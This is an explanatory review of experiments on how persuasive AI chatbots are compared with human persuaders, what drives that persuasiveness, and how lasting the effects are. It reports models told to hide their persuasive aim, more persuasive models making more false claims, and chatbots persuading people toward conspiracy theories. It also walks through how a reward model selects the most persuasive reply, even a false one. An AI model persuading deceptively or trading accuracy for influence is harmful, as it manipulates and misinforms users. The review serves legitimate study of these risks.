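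The tournament winners and the debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation:

bonus = £15 × (the person's persuasive effect ÷ the AI's effect)

Someone half as persuasive as the AI would therefore earn £7.50 per conversation on top of their hourly pay. The four best performers in each skilled group won prizes of £250 to £1,000.

| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect against a neutral chat | AI's lead |
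|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | £12 | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament-selected laypeople (87) | £24 | 4 days' notice; about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters (56) | £30 | 21 days' notice; about 8 hours of paid research; about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers (19) | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

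The AI moved people by about 13 percentage points. The debaters had nearly twice the effect of the random laypeople, so selection and preparation helped the humans, but every human group had a much smaller effect than the AI.

An average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately. The highest human estimate was 9.9 pp, 4 pp below the AI's average in the same analysis. This method pulls extreme scores towards the group average, which is sensible when each person has held only a handful of conversations but could obscure someone who really is exceptional. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 human estimates were nominally above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance alone.

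AI's lead over human persuaders held on all ten proposals, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points. It was larger among people who initially opposed a proposal. Of these, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

The evidence is against the idea that the humans lost because they competed with the AI on facts, when people are better at telling stories and listening. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-heavy ones, and the AI still led by 6.0 pp.

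### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether human persuaders could improve by studying the AI, as players of some board games have by studying the programs that beat them. They invited 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour coaching sessions. The debaters could chat with the AI and read its instructions. They could also go through their own earlier conversations, see how far each one had changed the other person's mind, and ask what the AI would have said at any point.

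After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp, which could be due to chance, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 pp. That gap is best compared with the 6.0 pp gap in the first experiment, because the 4.6 pp gap in the table pools the AI's results across three experiments. Eight hours of coaching might be too little to change habits built up over an average of nine years, so longer training could do more.

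In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply averaging 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. For some participants in the second experiment, the researchers made the AI wait about 92 seconds before replying and keep its messages to a similar length to the debaters'.

Getting the length right was awkward because the models only loosely followed instructions about it. Some kept writing too much and others too little. The researchers therefore corrected the target each day:

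new target = (desired average − share collected × average so far) ÷ (1 − share collected)

Suppose the desired average is 50 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first half of the conversations. The new target is (50 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 40 words, which brings the overall average back to 50 if the model meets that target.

Under these limits the AI's advantage disappeared, and it tied with the coached debaters (difference 0.0 pp, confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). The unrestricted AI beat the restricted one by 4.2 pp. Because participants were randomly assigned to the two versions, this is good evidence that length and speed together caused much of the AI's lead, but the researchers changed both at once, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. They also matched length and speed per message, not per conversation. People exchanged more messages with the restricted AI than with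 the coached debaters (6.4 turns against 4.7), so it still had more chances to persuade them.

### Does the AI win by making more claims?

Longer messages have room for more facts, and Hackenburg and colleagues think this is why the AI is more persuasive. They used an automated system to count the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure known as claim density. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the restricted AI about 12.

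They then compared 13 groups of persuaders, some human and some AI. The average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. On such a scale, going from 5 claims to 10 counts for as much as going from 20 to 40. The pattern also held among the human groups alone. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

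People's ratings of the conversations also fit this explanation. The restricted AI scored about 12 points lower than the unrestricted one on the strength of its arguments and on how much people felt they had learned. The gap was about half as large for how understood people felt and how enjoyable they found it, and people found the restricted AI more human.

This is still a correlation, because nobody randomly assigned persuaders to make 5 claims or 30. A persuader who makes many claims may also know the subject better or choose better arguments. The 13 points are also group averages, which tend to correlate more strongly than results from individual conversations. The speed limit was a true experiment, but it changed message length, the wait between messages and the number of claims at the same time.

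Hackenburg and colleagues report that the debaters' 54% increase amounted to 1.6 extra claims, which implies that the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation. The restricted AI made more than twice as many, yet did no better. Perhaps the debaters' individual claims were more persuasive, or people can only take in a limited number.

Even if claims do cause persuasion, this could be because each one adds a little, because a longer list is more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about, or because people treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. The last explanation would be the most worrying, since bad claims would then work just as well as good ones. The number of accurate claims predicted less of the variation in persuasiveness (75%) than the total number of claims did (89%). Participants' sense of whether their partner had lied was also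 almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong.

Liu and colleagues instead attributed Claude's success in the quiz to its confident language. They found that Claude used more words like "completely" and "totally", and that persuaders who used more of these words succeeded more often. Hackenburg and colleagues also checked for this, but found that their AI used fewer such words than the humans did. The tasks differed, however, and sounding certain may matter a lot on a trivia question with two possible answers, because there is less to explain.

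### Raising money for charity

Participants give up nothing when they move a slider to report a changed attitude towards a policy. But in the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and asked them afterwards how much of it they wanted to give to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve.

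Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p a person, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 points. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give something (a difference of 6.0 points), but the larger difference was in how much the donors gave.

This is the best evidence that the AI's advantage extends to behaviour, and most people would call the goal good. But giving away 20p of a small windfall you have only just received is a much smaller commitment than setting up a monthly donation. Dividing 21.3 by 6.6 also makes the AI look about three times as effective as the canvassers, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pp.

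### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. 2,782 people from the three policy experiments gave new ratings, typically ten months after the conversation.

| Effect on attitudes, same conversations | Straight afterwards | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp |

About 85% of the AI's effect had gone. The small effect that remained was statistically distinguishable from zero, while the humans' remaining effect was not. The AI's effect was still 1.5 percentage points larger than the humans' (confidence interval 0.5 to 2.4). Participants' wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain an effect that lasts this long.

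About four and a half months later, the researchers gave returning participants another £1 and the same choice. They detected no lasting effect on donations from either the AI or the canvassers, and no difference between the two.

The researchers registered a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for the follow-up, so they had more freedom in how to analyse the follow-up. However, they used the same statistical models as before, and people who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a human. Most participants in the policy experiments had held several conversations, but each one within an experiment was about a different proposal, so the follow-up did not test repeated persuasion on one subject. A health chatbot might talk to someone every day for weeks, and these experiments don't show whether such repetition would sustain the effect or whether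 people would tire of it, as the quiz takers seem to have done with Claude.

### Strangers, typing, for money

All of these conversations took place in writing, which suits a language model. The debaters' 54 words in 95 seconds is about 34 words a minute, and people talk several times faster. If the AI wins by getting more information across, its lead might shrink in a spoken conversation, because a human can keep up and a listener can take in only so much. Tone of voice and physical presence might also help the human. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in text.

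The chat software also slowed the humans down. To keep them from secretly using AI, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and nobody could start typing until the other person had replied. A real campaign worker could paste in a prepared answer, and the AI's advantage might have been smaller if the humans in the experiment could have done the same.

The human persuaders in these experiments were strangers to the people they tried to persuade. A smoker has reasons to listen to her own doctor, or to a friend who quit last year, that she doesn't have for listening to a stranger. None of the experiments compared an AI with someone the listener already trusted, which is the comparison that matters most for a health service considering replacing counsellors.

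The participants were volunteers who earned about £12 an hour. Many took part several times, but the AI was already more persuasive than the human persuaders in their first session. These volunteers may be easier to persuade than most people, and long, fact-filled messages may work less well on people who can stop reading at any time. The effects measured in ordinary use are much smaller.

### Chatbots and political advertising

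Most voters see adverts but never have a long conversation with a champion debater or a canvasser, so advertising is a more realistic comparison for a political campaign. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) made that comparison. Chatbots argued for a candidate before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The American experiment had 2,306 participants, and each conversation lasted about six minutes (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

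Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that when the conversation was about policy, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

The 3.9-point shift is roughly four times the effect of traditional adverts tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections, but the pro-Trump chatbot's effect was only about one and a half times that of the adverts. These figures come from separate studies of different elections, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to see either an advert or a chatbot. People also spent six minutes with the chatbot, much longer than they give most adverts.

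Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. This common figure is also not directly comparable with the chatbots' effects, because it is a share of votes and their effects are mostly shifts on a preference scale. Science News reports that the American conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote.

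The effects may have been larger in Canada and Poland because people there had less fixed opinions of the candidates than Americans had of Trump and Harris. Consistent with this, Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift came in an extra experiment, in which 500 people discussed a proposal in Massachusetts to legalise psychedelic drugs. Many voters probably had no settled view on the subject.

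Lin and colleagues' results also support the idea that factual claims matter, because their chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate. The researchers had told every chatbot to be accurate, but those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims in all three countries.

Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the American effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a smaller share remained after most of a year, which is consistent with an effect that keeps fading. A campaign would therefore do best to hold its conversations shortly before people vote, and it would need its opponents' supporters to agree to them. Waldron reports that David Rand, one of the project's senior researchers, calls getting people to engage with a chatbot at all a high bar. An advert,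 by contrast, only has to appear between videos that people were already going to watch.

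## Experiments on what makes AI persuasive

A chatbot's persuasiveness might come from the size of its model, how its developers trained it, its instructions, or what it knows about the person it is talking to. Who can build a persuasive chatbot depends on which of these matters most. If size matters most, only a few rich companies could build one, but if training or instructions matter most, a small health charity or a small gang of fraudsters could too.

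*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to separate these factors. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated political statements from 0 to 100, and most then talked to one of 19 models that tried to move them towards one side. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The table shows how much each factor added to the models' effect on attitudes.

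| Factor | Comparison | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Ten times the computing power in initial training | +1.6 pp |
| Developer's post-training | GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | +3.5 pp |
| Reward model (open models) | Sending the reply that a second model scores as most persuasive | +2.3 pp |
| Reward model (commercial models) | The same | +0.6 pp |
| Imitation (open models) | Further training on about 9,000 persuasive conversations | +0.3 pp (could be chance) |
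| Instructions | Telling the model to use facts and evidence, against "Be as persuasive as you can" | +2.3 pp |
| Personal information | Giving the model information about the user | +0.4 pp |

The study is best known for finding that post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and prompting by up to 27%. These are relative increases, not percentage points. The instruction to use facts, for example, raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 percentage points, a 27% increase. The 51% was the largest gain from post-training, and the reward model's gain averaged about 32% across the open models.

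To isolate the effect of model size, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave the same conversational training to open models, which anyone can download and retrain. The largest was about 800 times the size of the smallest, and larger models were reliably more persuasive. Among commercial models, which each company trains in its own undisclosed way, size was a poor predictor of persuasiveness. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, yet their persuasiveness differed by more than the 3.2 percentage points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

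### How a reward model picks the more persuasive reply

A reward model is a second AI system that scores the replies of the first. In this study it scored them on how far they were likely to change the user's mind:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, along with each person's ratings before and after.
2. They trained another copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to a given point and predict how persuasive it would turn out to be.
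3. In each new conversation, the chatbot drafted at least 12 different replies to the user's latest message.
4. The reward model scored every draft.
5. The user saw only the draft with the highest score, and the process began again with the next message.

Suppose a chatbot is arguing for a tax on sugary drinks, and the user objects that it would hurt poor families. Here are three drafts of its reply, with invented scores.

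| Draft reply | Checkable claims | False claims | Predicted shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathises and asks what the user would prefer | 0 | 0 | 0.8 points |
| Describes what happened to prices in one country | 1 | 0 | 1.4 points |
| Gives four figures on prices, diets and tooth decay | 4 | 1 | 2.1 points |

The user receives the third draft. The score measures only persuasion, so a draft neither gains nor loses points because its figure is false.

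The method worked much better on open models than on commercial ones. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' drafts may have been too similar for the choice between them to matter much. With a reward model, an open model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A health charity could therefore build a persuasive chatbot cheaply, and so could someone who wanted to avoid the safeguards on commercial models.

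Imitating persuasive conversations did little in this study, but imitation may work in other settings. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) took a small open model with its safeguards removed and trained it on examples of persuasive arguments. Among 835 participants, its texts changed attitudes by 0.30 SD more than texts the same model wrote without that training. A further stage, which trained the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments, added almost nothing (0.03 SD). Participants read single texts and couldn't reply, so the two studies tested different skills. A model may learn from examples to write a good essay without learning to answer objections.

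### Facts help, but not in every model

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also compared eight sets of instructions, and the one telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best. Simply telling the model to be persuasive worked better than two methods that people have used in face-to-face campaigning: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

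The instructions that produced more checkable claims tended to change more minds, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 percentage points. Across all the versions of the chatbots, claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness. This fits with Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' finding that the effect was smaller when they limited the AI's speed and message length, and with experiments on correcting false beliefs, where facts also seem to produce much of the effect.

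*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction on newer models, with mixed results. In two experiments with 19,145 participants, chatbots discussed either a higher minimum wage or cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. The table shows how much each model raised the share of people who agreed with the position it argued for in the second experiment, run in November 2025.

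| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 pp | 20.3 pp |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 pp | 11.0 pp |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 pp | 13.6 pp |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 pp | 13.7 pp |

The margins of error are wide, roughly 5 to 10 points either way, but the older GPT-4.1 was also less persuasive with this instruction in the first experiment. Averaged over both sets of instructions, Claude came first and Grok last in both experiments. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the ranking is of limited use. But an instruction that makes one model more persuasive can make another less so, and a health service that switches models would need to test its chatbot again.

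The first experiment also made a randomized comparison between chatbots and a human advert, which the election studies in the previous section did not. On tuition, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 pp on average and a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 pp, but people spent much more time with the chatbots.

Chen, Kalla and Le had another model rate how much the chatbot used each of ten strategies in each conversation. People's attitudes changed most in conversations where the chatbot suggested something to do, such as phoning a representative, and GPT-5 did this unusually often when its only instruction was to persuade. Attitudes changed by almost the same amount however much the chatbot cited sources and numbers. But nobody randomly assigned the strategies, so we can't tell from the ratings which ones changed people's minds. A chatbot may, for example, suggest phoning a representative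 mainly to people who are already persuaded, and keep arguing with those who aren't.

### Why more persuasive models were less accurate

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of each of the 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. On a sample of claims, its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. But several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

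| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a reward model (open models) | +2.3 pp | −2.2 pp |
| Newer GPT-4o in place of older | +3.5 pp | −12.5 pp |
| Telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts | Higher | 62%, against 78% with other instructions |
| Training on persuasive conversations | No clear change | +4.9 pp |
| Telling a large open model to make facts up | No clear change | −2.5 pp |
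| Using a larger open model | Higher | Higher |

The researchers also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training, instructions and use of personal data would move people by 15.9 pp on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 pp. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% for the average chatbot in the study. That is about seven inaccurate claims instead of one, and about sixteen accurate ones instead of five.

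The last two rows of the table are evidence that falsehoods don't cause the extra persuasion. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, and larger open models were more persuasive and more accurate. Conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The test of telling a model to make things up was weak, though, because the model's share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

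Accuracy more likely falls because persuasive models make more claims. A model that has to produce 25 facts about rent control instead of 10 will probably run out of facts it can state reliably, and a reward model that scores only persuasion won't lower its score for guessing. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

The researchers observed a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy in these models, but they haven't shown that it is necessary. They did not try a reward model that scored accuracy as well as persuasion, which would be the obvious way to test whether a chatbot can keep most of its effect without the errors.

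A health service shouldn't choose between versions of a chatbot by persuasiveness alone, because the version that convinces more parents to vaccinate may also make more false claims.

### Knowing the user

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that personalisation made AI only slightly more persuasive, though many people worry that AI will use personal data to find the argument that works best on each individual. They tested three methods: giving the model the person's initial rating and their explanation of it, training models on conversations labelled with details such as age, gender and party, and building a reward model that used all of this information. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

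The gain from extra data about the user may be so small because an ordinary chatbot also adapts to what the user says. A user who says she opposes a sugar tax because her mother runs a corner shop reveals more about what would persuade her than her age and gender could. The experiments measured only what the extra data added to this adaptation.

Some earlier studies found larger effects from tailoring. As Dalmiere and colleagues recount, Matz and colleagues (2024) ran four studies with 1,788 participants and found that messages ChatGPT tailored to the reader were significantly more influential than generic ones. Those readers couldn't tell the AI anything about themselves, so the tailoring had more to add. Some of the results were also ratings of how persuasive a message seemed, which are a poor guide to its effect. Debates run by Salvi and colleagues also suggested a large benefit, but their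 correction showed that the difference could be due to chance.

But the lack of a conversation can't be the whole explanation, because Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored messages nor conversations did much better than one generic message. The evidence for a small effect is stronger, since it comes from a much larger sample and several methods of personalisation.

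Noticing personalisation may not protect people from it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants ranked options with an AI's help. They clearly noticed when the AI drew on their personal context, but their rankings still moved towards its own.

All of this evidence comes from brief contact, whereas a health chatbot might talk to someone every day. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had a memory of earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire about the user, and a third had neither. The study measured whether people were inclined to take the chatbot's advice, but it was not a test of persuasion because the chatbots did not argue for a position.

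Repeated use mattered more than personalisation. With every version of the chatbot, people felt closer to it over the days, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. On the first day, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice than people without one, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. That gap then roughly halved for the version with the questionnaire.

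People were also less willing to take advice from the version with a memory, even on the first day, when its memory was still empty. Both personalised versions had instructions on how to tailor their replies, and Akbulut and colleagues think these instructions may explain the difference. A chatbot that acts as if it knows someone can seem presumptuous, whether or not it has any information about them.

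Growing trust doesn't necessarily make people's opinions easier to change. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) reports that people's convictions tended to stay near where they started, even after repeated conversations with an AI. Those who did change their minds tended to trust AI more and to be more agreeable and outgoing. They also tended to enjoy hard thinking more, so carelessness alone doesn't explain why some people are easier to persuade.

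Future chatbots could have far more information about the people they talk to than the ones in these experiments did. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system for conversations that recur over several years. It keeps four records on each person: what they discussed, how trusting and receptive they currently are, which strategies have worked on them, and what concessions they have made. A smoking counsellor could use such records to avoid repeating advice that had failed, and a salesperson could use them to repeat whatever had overcome a customer's resistance last time. We can infer little about how persuasive such a system could be from the small effect of knowing someone's age and party.

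### Arguing back

The user's behaviour in the conversation also matters. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino ran with a colleague, Jung, on everyday questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, with the same instruction to argue against the participant's view. Some participants knew they were chatting with an AI, while others thought they were chatting with another person.

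People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino suggests that people enjoy changing someone else's mind but assume that an AI's views are fixed, so they don't bother arguing. Arguing makes people harder to persuade because they remind themselves why they hold their view.

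Further experiments support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, when they gave participants the goal of persuading it, and when participants read a message they couldn't answer. If people trusted AI more than they trusted other people, the label should have made that message more persuasive too.

Other studies have found that people are open to an AI's arguments. Stanford University (2025) reports research by Lu and Tormala in which people were more receptive to opposing views, and more willing to share them, when they thought the views came from an AI. Salvi and colleagues found that debaters agreed more with opponents they took to be AI. That result is weaker evidence, because the debaters were guessing, and losing an argument may have led them to guess that their opponent was an AI.

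However, Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) describes University of Michigan research finding that people turn against chatbots that disagree with them on social issues. The topic may explain the difference, since an argument for evening exercise is less likely to insult people. People can also dislike a chatbot and still be persuaded by it.

MIT Sloan reports on a study in which management consultants challenged a model's advice on a business case. The more they objected, the harder the model defended its original answer. This gives some support to the view that arguing with an AI is a waste of effort.

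Telling people they are talking to an AI respects their right to know, but these findings suggest that it may also lower their guard, so it may not make them safer. A lowered guard could be useful in health counselling, because a smoker who feels no need to defend herself might listen to advice that she would reject from her sister. But if she stops objecting, the counsellor may never learn that she tried patches last year and they gave her a rash.

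### Changing minds and getting people to act

Nearly all of these experiments measured attitudes, which are only a step towards behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured both in their petition experiments with 14,779 participants in the UK. Conversations averaging seven minutes increased the share of people who signed by 12.8 pp in the first experiment and 19.7 pp in the second. The researchers instructed the models to hide that they were trying to persuade, so the models would fail the test of openness about the aim.

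The chatbot versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most people to sign the petition. In the first experiment, telling the model to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but the effect on signing was about the same (12 and 13 percentage points). In the second, giving information was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures.

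| Strategy | What the chatbot did | Effect on signing |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Chose freely among the other seven | +23.7 pp |
| Concrete plans | Helped the person decide when, where and how to act | +21.2 pp |
| Rising commitment | Led the person from shared values to a pledge | +20.6 pp |
| Information on the issue | Gave facts and expert findings | +16.2 pp |

The other four strategies, which included stirring up emotion and asking people to imagine regretting inaction, fell between the last two rows.

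Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the effects on attitudes and on signing, either across 15 versions of the chatbot in the first experiment (0.05) or across the eight strategies in the second (0.18). Both correlations rest on few data points. With 15, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. All the strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes a correlation hard to detect. The results show that a chatbot's effect on attitudes is an unreliable guide to its effect on behaviour, even for something as easy as signing a petition, but they don't show that attitudes are irrelevant to action.

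The two effects also occurred mostly in different people. Attitudes changed mainly among those who didn't already support the petition, while the increase in signing came mainly from those who did.

Many people who need health advice are like the second group. A smoker who has wanted to quit for years might benefit more from deciding what to do when a colleague offers her a cigarette than from another lecture on lung cancer. A parent who believes that a vaccine is dangerous may need facts, but one who hasn't got round to booking an appointment needs a date and a phone number. A chatbot that gives both parents the same facts might improve attitudes measured in a survey but lead to few appointments.

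Different strategies had similar results, which is good news for a health service that wants to avoid manipulation. Helping people make concrete plans got as many signatures as leading them step by step to a pledge, and it should work just as well if the chatbot explains what it is doing and why.

But people sign a petition only once, while a smoker who decides to quit has to resist every craving, usually without a chatbot open. Hackenburg and colleagues list vaccination and dieting among the behaviours that future experiments should test.

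## Experiments on correcting false beliefs

Experiments on false beliefs give better evidence of whether persuasion leaves people better informed. An experiment that changes views on rent control can't show this, because people can reasonably disagree about the policy. Most of the false-belief experiments concern conspiracy theories, which explain events as secret plots by powerful people. Some conspiracies are real, but the evidence against many popular theories is overwhelming.

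Psychologists long doubted that evidence would do much to change the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories, because they thought the theories met a need for identity or belonging. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested another explanation, that earlier corrections had been too general. As MIT Sloan explains, the theories and the arguments for them differ from believer to believer, so a human debunker won't have an answer ready for an argument they haven't heard, while a language model usually will.

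### The 2024 study and its correction

In the *Science* study that began this line of work, about 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. They then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which either argued against the theory or discussed something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average, according to Neuroscience News.

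In the first experiment, belief fell by 21% on average after a debunking conversation and by 1% after an unrelated one (The Star, *Why AI is better than humans at talking people out of their conspiracy theory beliefs*, 2024). These are percentages of the starting rating, so a 21% fall would take a rating of 80 out of 100 to about 63. The effect was still there when the researchers asked again after ten days and after two months. Belief in conspiracy theories the chatbot hadn't mentioned also fell slightly.

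The corrections lasted much better than the changes in the experiments on political attitudes, where most of the effect faded within months. This may be because people seldom hear a correction rebutted, whereas voters hear from the other side every day. But nobody has compared the two kinds of persuasion over the same period.

*Science* later attached an expression of concern, a warning short of a retraction, to the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan reports that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 the researchers released corrected data, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The effect is still about 20% and present at two months.

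The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

### One conversation, step by step

Suppose a man thinks NASA faked the moon landings. The example is invented, but the procedure and the chatbot's two main points come from the experiments.

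1. He names the theory and explains why he finds it convincing. In the photographs, he says, the flag seems to be waving, although there is no wind on the moon.
2. A language model condenses his answer into one statement, such as "NASA staged the moon landings, as the waving flag shows."
3. He rates his confidence in the statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and chooses 80.
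4. The chatbot, which has his answers, starts with the flag. A horizontal rod along the top edge held it out, so it looks as if it is flying.
5. He replies that NASA could have faked that too. The chatbot answers that thousands of people would have had to keep the secret for more than fifty years.
6. After a third exchange he rates the same statement again and chooses 69.

A general leaflet about the moon landings might never mention the flag, the one thing he wanted explained. He still thinks the landings were probably faked. His eleven-point change is about average for this kind of conversation in one of the later experiments, and most participants also stayed on the "true" side of the scale.

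### Removing one ingredient at a time

The original conversations had many features that might have made them work, including a machine that seemed neutral, a friendly tone, long replies and a lot of facts. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested which of these mattered by removing or changing them one at a time. The first of its two experiments had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4.

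| Version | What was different | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing: a close copy of the 2024 conversation | 10.9 |
| Aim disclosed | People knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Debate | People thought of the exchange as a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
| Inform only | The AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
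| Short replies | The AI wrote about half as many words | 13.8 |
| General statement | The statement people rated left out their own evidence | 13.3 |
| Early rating | People rated the theory before setting out their evidence | 10.3 |
| No facts | The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the no-facts version did clearly worse than the standard one. In that version, the chatbot still said the theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and emotional appeals. It often asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11.

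The general statement and the early rating were checks on the measurement. If the man in the example gave up his point about the flag, he might lower his rating of a statement that mentions the flag while still believing in the hoax as firmly as before. But belief fell just as much when people rated a statement that left out the evidence.

The experiment could reliably detect only large differences, of six or seven points. Disclosing the chatbot's aim, for example, might have reduced its effect by as much as six points or increased it by as much as two. For each version except no-facts, the researchers estimated at least a 97% chance that it kept at least half of the standard effect. A health service that openly says what its chatbot is for can therefore expect to keep much of the benefit, though perhaps not all.

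The result for short replies is probably consistent with the finding that AI persuades by making many claims, because the shorter conversations still contained about 18 claims, compared with 26 in the standard ones. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited the speed and length of their AI's replies, it went from about 37 claims to 12 and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. On the logarithmic scale they used, the cut from 26 to 18 is about a third as large, so the expected loss would be roughly 1.5 points. The experiment with short replies was too small to detect a loss of that size.

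The second experiment had 903 participants and used GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a standard conversation and by 1.4 after an unrelated one, which served as the control. Among participants who began above the midpoint, 23% of those who had the standard conversation ended below it, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Another group received a single tailored message that answered the reasons they had already given for their belief. They had no chance to reply, and their belief fell by 11.8 points. After adjusting for the control group, the single message had about 79% of the conversation's effect, though the true figure could be anywhere from 58% to all of it.

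Deference to AI explains little of the drop in belief. Across three experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but belief still fell by about 11 points among those with low trust. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 people in which debunking also worked when participants thought the AI was a human expert.

The instruction for the no-facts version removed sources, precise claims and reasoning all at once, so "facts" is a loose name for what it lacked. Still, most of the effect seems to come from relevant evidence and argument, which makes it rational persuasion by Google DeepMind's definition as long as the evidence is sound. In the 2024 study, 99.2% of claims were accurate, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. But *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*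 (2026) reports that chatbots can also persuade people when they argue in favour of conspiracy theories.

### When the news is only days old

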